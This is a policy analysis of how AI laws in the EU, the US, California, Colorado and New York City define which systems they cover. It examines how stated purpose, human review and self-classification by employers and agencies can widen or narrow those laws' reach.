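Software can also change after release while its stated purpose stays the same. Under the Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one.

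In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that these rules contain an unstated theory of when a system remains the same system. To make the theory explicit, Ferrario adapts a philosophical account of human-made objects. Under this account, a system remains the same system if it keeps its technical function, its standards for working properly (such as accuracy and fairness), and its overall level of performance against those standards.

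One of Ferrario's examples is hospital software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the software explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make their own modifications. Accuracy remains stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. The software has sorted patients by priority throughout, so a test based only on purpose would support the provider's view. Under Ferrario's criteria, the system has probably become a new one because the standards for working properly have changed, unless the provider had planned for these changes.

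Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time are the same. If a reseller offers the triage software under another name with a different interface, and the original turns out to be faulty, the authorities have no clear basis for deciding whether to extend a recall to the reseller's version. Relabelling can cause this problem even when both companies accept that their products are high-risk.

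Ferrario recommends that providers describe intended purposes in terms that others can test, and that they weight measures such as accuracy, safety and fairness and combine them into an overall level. A change of level would prompt a new assessment, while small fluctuations would not. Ferrario has not tested this conceptual proposal as a compliance procedure. Its main weakness is that the weights depend on the designer and the context, so a provider could choose weights that let an improvement in accuracy hide a decline in fairness. Ferrario wants providers to declare and justify their choices, which would make this easier to notice but would not prevent it.

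Whether an update creates a new system will also matter for products already on sale. Under the amended Act, most high-risk systems released before the new duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully releases one unit before then, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. Shortlist's maker could release the software in November 2027 and then describe every later update as minor. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

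### Wellness products and medical devices

American medical device law gives less weight to the maker's own description. A product is a device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for objective evidence of that intent, which under 21 CFR 801.4 can include labels, advertising and spoken statements, as well as the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer is only one piece of evidence. However, a maker's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device for something else does not by itself prove that the maker intends that use.

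In 2016 Congress exempted software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, later offered Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure. The company presented it as a wellness feature. In July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter saying that the feature was a medical device offered without authorisation.

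In its letter to WHOOP, the FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company's disclaimers. WHOOP replied that blood pressure is no different from heart rate or breathing rate, which wearable devices already display and doctors also use. The comparison points to a weakness in the FDA's argument, since many ordinary measurements have some connection with disease. But people commonly use blood pressure readings to decide whether they need treatment, and a falsely normal reading could persuade someone with hypertension not to see a doctor, whether the app calls the number a diagnosis or an insight. The FDA issued new guidance on wellness products in January 2026, so the letter reflects its earlier policy.

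A company that says its chatbot treats depression is making a medical claim, while one that sells the same chatbot as a coach for everyday stress has a good argument that it is a wellness product. People with depression may use either one in the same way. The FDA could discount the "coach" label if, for example, the company advertised to patients or built in a questionnaire for depressive symptoms. A company that avoided such evidence would be much harder for the FDA to regulate, even if many of its users were ill.

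California's Senate Bill 243, which became law in October 2025, relies less on the company's intent. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators' duties include having a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A product with these abilities meets the definition even if the company calls it a coach. The definition may be too broad, because a general assistant with a good memory could also meet it.

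The law's exclusions, which are also mostly functional, narrow it again. They exempt bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. They also exempt video-game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm, and smart-speaker voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A company cannot properly claim the productivity exclusion just because it advertises its chatbot for office work, since "only" refers to how people use the bot, though the best evidence of that use is in the company's own chat records.

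### Driving automation

The maker's intention determines a car's level of automation under J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. The levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the software does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software can also bring the car to safety without a driver's help in the conditions the manufacturer designed it for.

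A car's driving automation level depends on the manufacturer's design intent. Two cars can behave identically on the same street and have different levels, because one manufacturer expects the driver to supervise and the other does not. The level is based on intent because drivers use it to learn what they have to do, and a car that completes one trip without help may still need supervision on the next.

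In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without California's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. State law defined an autonomous vehicle by its capability to drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because an employee behind the wheel monitored them constantly. It compared them to Teslas with Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that did not require a permit.

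California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of sixteen cars about a week after the launch. Uber moved them to Arizona and returned to California with a permit in 2017. The department had the better argument, because its testing rules already required a person behind the wheel, and Uber's interpretation would have exempted the tests the permit was for. The person made the cars safer to test but did not change what Uber was developing the technology to do.

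Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" package is a harder case for California's autonomous vehicle permits, which apply from Level 3 upwards. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that became public in 2021, Tesla classified the package's city-driving feature as Level 2. It explained that the feature could not reliably deal with hazards such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver had to keep watching for them. The product's name suggested much more independence than its legal classification did. In January 2022, the department told a state senator that it was reconsidering its view of the feature, partly because of videos showing dangerous use.

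Unlike Uber, Tesla was selling a finished feature to customers and could point to specific limitations that made supervision necessary. A higher classification might also have encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. But Tesla can improve the software through updates for years, and the feature can remain at Level 2 as long as the company designs it for a supervising driver. As errors become rarer, drivers may find it harder to stay alert for the ones that remain. A regulator could instead look at how often drivers have to intervene and how well they do it, but it would need the manufacturer's data.

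## Rules that depend on how far a machine makes the decision

Many laws on hiring, lending and public benefits cover software only if it plays a large enough part in a decision about someone. An employer's duties then depend on how its recruiters use the software as well as on which product it bought, so two companies can use the same product and only one has to comply. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* makes this point about rules in California, Colorado and Illinois, which depend on how people use a system rather than how developers build it.

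These definitions depend on what software does, so a company can't easily escape them by renaming its product. A company could instead try adding a human reviewer, who might examine every application or simply approve whatever the software suggests. Yew and colleagues compare this to American medical device law, where scholars have argued that a company can sometimes avoid regulation by having a medical professional review the software's output.

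### Five wordings and one recruiter

The narrowest wording, used in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers only solely automated decisions. Another covers software whose output is the "controlling" factor in a decision, meaning it outweighs every other factor. California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and a Colorado law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The broadest wordings cover almost any assistance. Illinois employers must tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions, and the state's draft rules apply whenever an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" such a decision, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*.

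Suppose 300 people apply for a job and Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring software, ranks them for a recruiter. "Yes" in the table means the wording probably covers this use.

| What the recruiter does | Solely automated (GDPR) | Controlling factor | Substantially replaces (California) | Materially influences (Colorado) | Any assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the software reject everyone below a set score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
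| Approves the top ten names without opening an application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads all 300 applications but gives the score the most weight | Arguable | Yes | No, if the recruiter is competent and free to disagree | Yes | Yes |
| Reads all 300 and uses the score only for close calls | No | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Ranks everyone unaided and uses the software only to translate applications | No | No | No | No | Yes |

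California defines "substantially replaces" so narrowly that it covers less than "controlling factor", even though it sounds broader.

The table also leaves out the most common case, in which software ranks the applications and a recruiter reads only the top twenty. An employer that looks at the hiring round as a whole can say that a recruiter made the decision, but the software alone rejected the applicant in 250th place. The GDPR and the Colorado law both refer to decisions about an individual, so it makes more sense to apply the test to each applicant separately.

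Rules with broader wording tend to impose lighter duties. The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas Illinois, whose wording is broader, mainly requires a notice. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* reports that states have turned to disclosure because tougher requirements, such as bias audits, have been difficult to pass.

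### Token review and credit scores in European courts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In their guidance, European data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated even if a person reviews it, when that person lacks the authority or competence to change it.

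Uber drivers tested such a rule in Amsterdam. Uber had deactivated their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that its staff had examined the cases before deciding. The district court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected much more evidence of what the staff had done, and in April 2023 it ruled that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications or shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers.

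In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in December 2023, the person who made the final decision worked for a different company from the one that calculated the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

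The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, dividing the work between two companies would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, could say that it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling brings "solely automated" closer to "controlling factor". If Shortlist's maker scored applicants on its own servers and employers rejected nearly everyone with a low score, the maker could be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The argument is weaker if each employer runs the software itself, since there may be no second company to hold responsible. It is also unclear how much reliance is enough. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the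 ruling gives less guidance about a recruiter who follows the ranking in seven out of ten cases.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify candidates that the tool is being used. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8.

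The statute covers tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, which employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *New York City Issues Proposed Regulations* (2022). If a recruiter consulted Shortlist's ranking to choose whom to interview, the ranking arguably assisted that decision substantially.

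The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined the phrase more narrowly. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* summarises it, the definition applies only if the output is the sole factor in the decision, the output is the most important in a set of criteria, or the employer uses the output to override conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. This is close to a "controlling factor" test, and to the "principal basis" test for AI that US federal agencies use.

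The department's definition is more precise than "substantially assist", but an employer can change the result by regrouping its criteria. Suppose an employer gives Shortlist's score 40% of the weight, and gives experience, a work sample and an interview 20% each. The score is the most important factor, so the law applies. If the employer combined the other three into a "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the score would no longer be the most important factor, although every applicant's total would stay the same. Many recruiters never write down any weights, which makes the test harder for an outsider to apply.

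Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, of 391 employers checked, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

It is tempting to conclude that more than 95% of these employers broke the law, but the figures can't show this. If the law covered only the 18 employers that posted audits, all of them complied with the publication rule. If it covered half of the 391, only about 9% of those did. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth, because an employer without an audit on its website may:

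- not use hiring software at all;
- use it, but give another factor more weight;
- have stopped using it because of the law;
- be breaking the law.

All four employers look the same to a job applicant. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* says employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. Some evidence also supports the third possibility. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

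The city's inspectors had similar difficulties. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, as the compliance website RiskTemplate reports in *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

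The difference between 17 and one suggests that better inspection would help even without a new definition. But the 17 were only possible violations, and confirming that the law applied would require evidence of how much weight each employer gave the software. The city could make that easier by requiring every employer that uses scoring software to publish either an audit or its reason for not needing one. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers that use the Article 6(3) filter to register their systems. Some employers would still give false reasons, but applicants and inspectors would know which claims to question.

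### California's "substantially replace"

California's rules on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. In California, technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, analyses it together with other relevant evidence, and has authority to decide differently.

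A recruiter who approves Shortlist's top ten without opening an application fails this test, so the rules apply. They don't apply if the recruiter passes, even if the score still carries the most weight in the decision. Earlier drafts would have covered the software in both cases because they included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a score that a person uses as a key factor. The state's privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025, so the rules don't cover many ordinary uses of ranking software.

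A good argument for this approach is that employers can avoid the rules by giving their recruiters training, information and authority, which should also improve the recruiters' decisions. But knowledge and authority are much easier to document than recruiters' analysis of applications. A very well-trained recruiter may still spend ten seconds on each application and follow the software's ranking. A regulator could check how often recruiters disagree with the software, though a low rate might only mean that the software is good.

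The rules also apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers, such as those with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue. Covered businesses must generally let people opt out of the technology or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But this duty does not apply to hiring software that only assesses how well applicants could do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A large employer that let Shortlist reject people automatically might therefore have to notify applicants without having to offer an opt-out or appeal.

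### Colorado's "materially influence"

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems that made important decisions about people or were a "substantial factor" in them. The act never took effect. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that no longer uses the high-risk category, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports. The new law also dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must instead give applicants notice. If an employer rejects an applicant, it must explain the software's role within thirty days. Rejected applicants can also ask to correct their data and to have a person reconsider the decision,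 where that is commercially reasonable.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts with a broad definition that includes any technology that processes personal data and computes an output people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The software does not have to learn or infer anything. A version of Shortlist that awarded points by hand-written rules could therefore count in Colorado, although it would probably not be an AI system under the EU's AI Act. The law does exempt spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning.

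The duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor, and it must affect the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. The 2024 act required only that the output be capable of altering the outcome. Proving that it did affect the outcome can be harder, because that may mean working out what a recruiter, for example, would have decided without the output.

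Renaming Shortlist a document organiser would do little to exempt it. The law exempts tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review, and a tool that ranks applicants by merit does more than organise them. Summaries are harder to classify. A tool that summarises an applicant's previous jobs is probably exempt, but it may not be if the summary calls the applicant "overqualified". In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) included opinions and characterisations among the outputs that could influence a decision.

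The department also asked the public to choose between two definitions of a de minimis factor. The first would have exempted only factors with a trifling, trivial or incidental effect. Under the second, a factor could be de minimis if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. If a recruiter used Shortlist's score only to settle close calls, the software would probably be covered under the first definition but might not be under the second. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, had already asked for a narrower test and cited California's. In October, the department chose the second definition.

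Both versions presumed that the software had influenced the decision if the outcome was consistent with its output and the decision-maker had either seen that output or seen only what the software had filtered. The employer could rebut this presumption with evidence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger it, and more accurate software would trigger it more often.

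Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. It can also be hard to say what counts as agreement, for instance when a recruiter hires the person Shortlist ranked fourth out of 300. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer usually has most of it. Without the presumption, applicants and regulators would have to show how much a recruiter relied on a score, which is much the same problem they face in New York.

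*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, by the recruiting newsletter writer Staney (2026), reports that the department adopted its rules on 19 November. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but this manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list cannot. Relevant evidence includes whether the manager had enough time, expertise and authority to reach an independent view.

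An employer could prepare for this by having recruiters record their own assessments before they open Shortlist's ranking. This would take longer but make them less likely to defer to the software. It would not help the 280 people whose applications the recruiter never reads, and the employer would struggle to show that anyone had independently reviewed those applications.

The rules are still untested in practice. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, Staney reports. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have sixty days to correct a violation.

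### Software makers and the employer's decision

Colorado's law depends more on stated purpose for software makers. They owe employers documentation only if they marketed, configured, contracted or sold the product for influencing consequential decisions. If Shortlist's maker consistently sold it for other purposes, an employer that used it to rank applicants could have duties under the law while the maker had none.

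A similar exemption covers chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations. The terms of use must prohibit using the output in consequential decisions, and nobody may have advertised, configured or "intended" the chatbot for that purpose. The law refers to the intention of "a person", which could include a recruiter who asks a general-purpose chatbot to choose between two applicants. If so, the recruiter can't rely on the exemption, even if the chatbot's terms prohibit this use.

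The same question about who makes the decision arises in American discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff and recruitment, after applying unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through its platform. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions.

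In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue. The judge found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to its software their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates. The judge distinguished the software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might also use to sort applicants but which takes no part in the decision. In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

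Workday has also lobbied for state AI bills to cover only tools that are the "controlling" factor in a decision. This would focus the duties on the software that most affects people's lives and spare employers from auditing every minor tool. But an employer could then argue that the law doesn't cover software that rejects most applicants, because recruiters make the final choice among the rest. The judge in *Mobley* considered what the software allegedly did to each applicant, and did not treat the employer's final say as decisive.

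### Autonomous weapons

Definitions of autonomous weapons also depend on human intervention. The Pentagon's policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Because the definition is based on what the weapon can do, it includes a weapon that an operator supervises and could stop. It does not include a system that only suggests targets for a soldier to approve, even if the soldier has only a few seconds for each one and approves nearly all of them. UN talks on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, began in Geneva in 2014, and governments have long disagreed about whether any rules should be binding. If they agree on a text that defines these weapons by the absence of human intervention, it will need to specify whether approving a target within a few seconds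 counts as intervention.

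## Government purchasing and agencies' classification of their own systems

Governments also write rules for the AI they buy and use. An agency is in much the same position as a New York employer under Local Law 144, because it wants the software and also decides whether the software belongs in the category that brings extra duties. Unlike most employers, the agency usually has to publish its decision.

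The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the US federal government's current rules in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Neither applies to AI inside national security systems.

### The "high-impact" category

OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies its main duties to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing and public services. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the category merged the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affects people's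 rights and AI that affects their safety.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a person. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop any use that does not comply.

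M-25-21 defines AI mostly by function. No system is too simple to count, which avoids the EU's difficulty in deciding whether regression is AI. The definition does exclude software that follows only human-written rules. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically exclude a system.

M-25-21 also lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, detecting fraud in government services and screening applicants for federal jobs. The list is circular because it covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and an agency contesting the classification would dispute whether its AI plays that role. The presumption is more useful because M-25-21 also requires a written explanation whenever an agency decides that a listed use is not high-impact.

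### Determinations, waivers and pilots

"An appropriate agency official" can decide that a system is not high-impact, and none of the high-impact duties then apply to it. The official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time, but OMB sees the notice only if it asks.

A waiver is harder to get, and it removes only specific duties while the use remains classified as high-impact. The Chief AI Officer must personally approve it, based on a written risk assessment showing that meeting the duty would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within thirty days and certify every year that it is still valid. Agencies must generally publish summaries of waivers and determinations, with their reasons.

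Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer. Where possible, people affected by a pilot must be able to opt out.

An agency that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to argue that its system falls outside the definition before it asks for a waiver. Everyone who judges that argument works for the agency, and M-25-21 also makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI there. This arrangement is practical because agency staff know how they use a tool and OMB could hardly examine thousands of uses itself. But OMB is unlikely to notice a weak determination unless it asks for the file.

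### Ranking applicants for federal jobs

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, explained how it would apply the test. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should ask what actually justifies a decision. If officials simply approve what the software produces, the use is high-impact even though they sign the decisions. The use typically isn't high-impact when an official independently reviews the application and can justify the decision from it.

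The guidance is more lenient about scores. Suppose an agency uses Shortlist, the hypothetical hiring software, to score 300 applicants against a crediting plan, the agency's own scheme for awarding points. Kupor would typically not treat this as high-impact if each score can be traced to the plan and the applicant's answers, and if an official reviews the material, confirms the score and certifies the result. The official may review "in summary form" how the software derived the score. Shortlist could therefore rank all 300 applicants without being a principal basis for the decision.

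There is a reasonable case for this, since people wrote the plan and an official who can trace a score can also correct it. But being able to justify a ranking doesn't show that the software had no influence on it. An official who first sees an applicant in 250th place can probably find something in the application that supports the ranking. The test in Colorado's hiring rules is whether the software affected the outcome, while the test in OPM's guidance is whether the file, which the agency writes, contains an independent reason for it.

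OPM also provides template wording for a determination, with blanks for the tool and the workflow and a box to tick for "not high-impact". OPM says the documented facts must support the answer, but it opens the memo by warning that agencies may be harming federal hiring by failing to adopt AI, so it is not neutral about the result. The memo gives only OPM's views, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

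### The 2025 federal inventories

Agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133 for 2024, which would make the growth 69% instead of 105%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of the listed uses, 1,818, were in operation or in pilots.

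AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in the same data. Agencies listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, so they rejected the presumption for at least about a fifth of the uses they acknowledged were on OMB's list. Those decisions may have been correct, since the list is broad and a tool that helps staff find documents in a benefits case may have little effect on the result.

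The number of high-impact tools that agencies disclose varies widely, as FedScoop notes. The Department of Veterans Affairs disclosed 174, more than any other agency, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An agency that runs hospitals should have more high-impact tools than one that studies the weather, so these differences are not good evidence that agencies are misclassifying their systems.

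To judge an agency's classification, an outsider needs to know what the software produces and what staff do with it. The Justice Department's inventory often doesn't explain this. One entry, for an FBI tool, gives the output only as "text", the Inquirer reports. That could mean a list of suspects or a transcript that an agent checks against a recording. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that thin entries make some of the more sensitive uses hard to judge fully. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute similarly complains that the department's descriptions are ambiguous.

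Agencies' inventories have long had incomplete entries. GAO, the audit office of Congress, earlier recommended that fifteen agencies add the missing information and bring their data into line with OMB's guidance.

For ordinary commercial software, an agency's classification can also determine whether the public sees a separate entry for a use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify certain common uses of off-the-shelf products on a form, but requires them to list each high-impact use individually. If an agency wrongly classifies one of these common uses as not high-impact, the public may have no description of it to question.

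### California's count of zero

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list all high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. Its wording is broader than "a principal basis" because it covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about education, employment, health care and criminal justice.

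The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for the first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Of these, 198 replied, and none reported a high-risk system. But California was using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend, according to the news story *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government*. The state had also used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people.

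The wording gave agencies some arguments for answering no. A tool counts as an automated decision system only if it issues "simplified output", such as a score, materially affects people, and assists or replaces a discretionary decision. A prison official could argue that regulations require the score, so there is no discretion, or that a counsellor who can override the score makes the decision. The second argument is weak because the law covers tools that merely assist. It is unclear whether any agency used either argument. According to an opinion piece in CalMatters (2026), a public records request for the data produced one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency.

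Self-reporting probably mattered more than the wording, because the count changed when the definition did not. In June 2026, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use:

- three that the prison department uses to assess prisoners and people on parole;
- one that flags possible fraud in unemployment claims;
- two that California State University uses to detect cheating and AI-written essays.

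One of the prison tools scores people from 1 to 5 by their risk of reoffending, using facts such as age and criminal record. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from two programmes that prepare people for release. The state had failed to report some of the six systems the year before, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools* reports that the Department of Technology said it found more systems because it had reviewed agencies' replies in more detail and asked further questions about their tools. This is plausible, but the questions went mainly to agencies that had already reported a high-risk system; the inventory describes interviews with them. Such interviews can remove a mistaken entry, but they are unlikely to find a system at an agency that said it had none.

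The department asked in one question whether a tool's output led to an immediate decision or went into a more comprehensive review. The statute makes no such distinction, and a tool can assist a decision in either case. An agency could easily infer from the question that a tool counts only if its output leads to an immediate decision.

Six agencies withdrew seven systems after reassessing them, and the department agreed each time. Most of the reasons are convincing. The transport department, for instance, withdrew two tools that inform general research and do not affect decisions about individuals. The Department of Rehabilitation's reason is harder to assess. The agency withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying that the system uses only compilations of data, which the law exempts. But the law does cover statistical modelling, and in its short explanation the agency does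 not say what "Modeling" refers to.

California could ask every agency to list all software that scores, ranks or flags people, and let the Department of Technology decide which tools are high-risk. This would take more work, and some agencies would still leave tools out. But agencies would find it harder to overlook a tool that produces a score than to convince themselves that the score is unimportant.

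### What counts as buying AI

An agency's first chance to classify a system comes before it signs the contract. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the purchasing memo M-25-22, tells agencies to identify foreseeable uses and make an initial judgement about whether any will be high-impact. A footnote describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision. It attributes this definition to M-25-21, but the wording in M-25-21 is "a principal basis". If an agency gives equal weight to Shortlist's score and an interview, the score may be a principal basis without being the primary one. An agency that relied on the footnote could then buy the software without planning for the duties that come with using it.

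The purchasing memo also exempts common commercial products that contain AI. To qualify, a product should be widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests corrections is probably exempt, unless people use it primarily for its AI features. This gives vendors some reason to sell an AI tool as one feature of a large office package. The exemption has less effect once staff start using the product, because M-25-21 applies to the AI function rather than the whole package. An agency's use of an AI feature in its spreadsheet software to rank benefit claims, for example, can still be high-impact.

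M-25-22 does not govern AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally, either. For example, it does not apply when an agency orders a website and the contractor's programmers write it with an AI coding assistant. Vought tells agencies to consider when to ask contractors to disclose such use.

### Chinese models under American names

A proposal from Congress would also cover the tools contractors use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. The committees studied where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The twelve recommendations include barring models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical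 infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

A definition by origin depends on a model's history, so in principle a seller cannot escape it by renaming the model. But that history may not be visible in the product. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

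Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese model, fine-tunes it on American legal documents and sells it to federal agencies as "Statute". Whether a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models would cover Statute depends on how the ban defines a Chinese model. The table compares three possible definitions, and "Yes" means the ban applies.

| Product | A Chinese company sells it | A Chinese developer trained the base model | A Chinese developer or model contributed to the training at any stage |
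|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model, from its developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statute, fine-tuned from a Chinese base | No | Yes | Yes |
| American base, trained further on a Chinese model's outputs | No | No | Yes |
| American base, fine-tuned and sold by a Chinese company | Yes | No | Yes |

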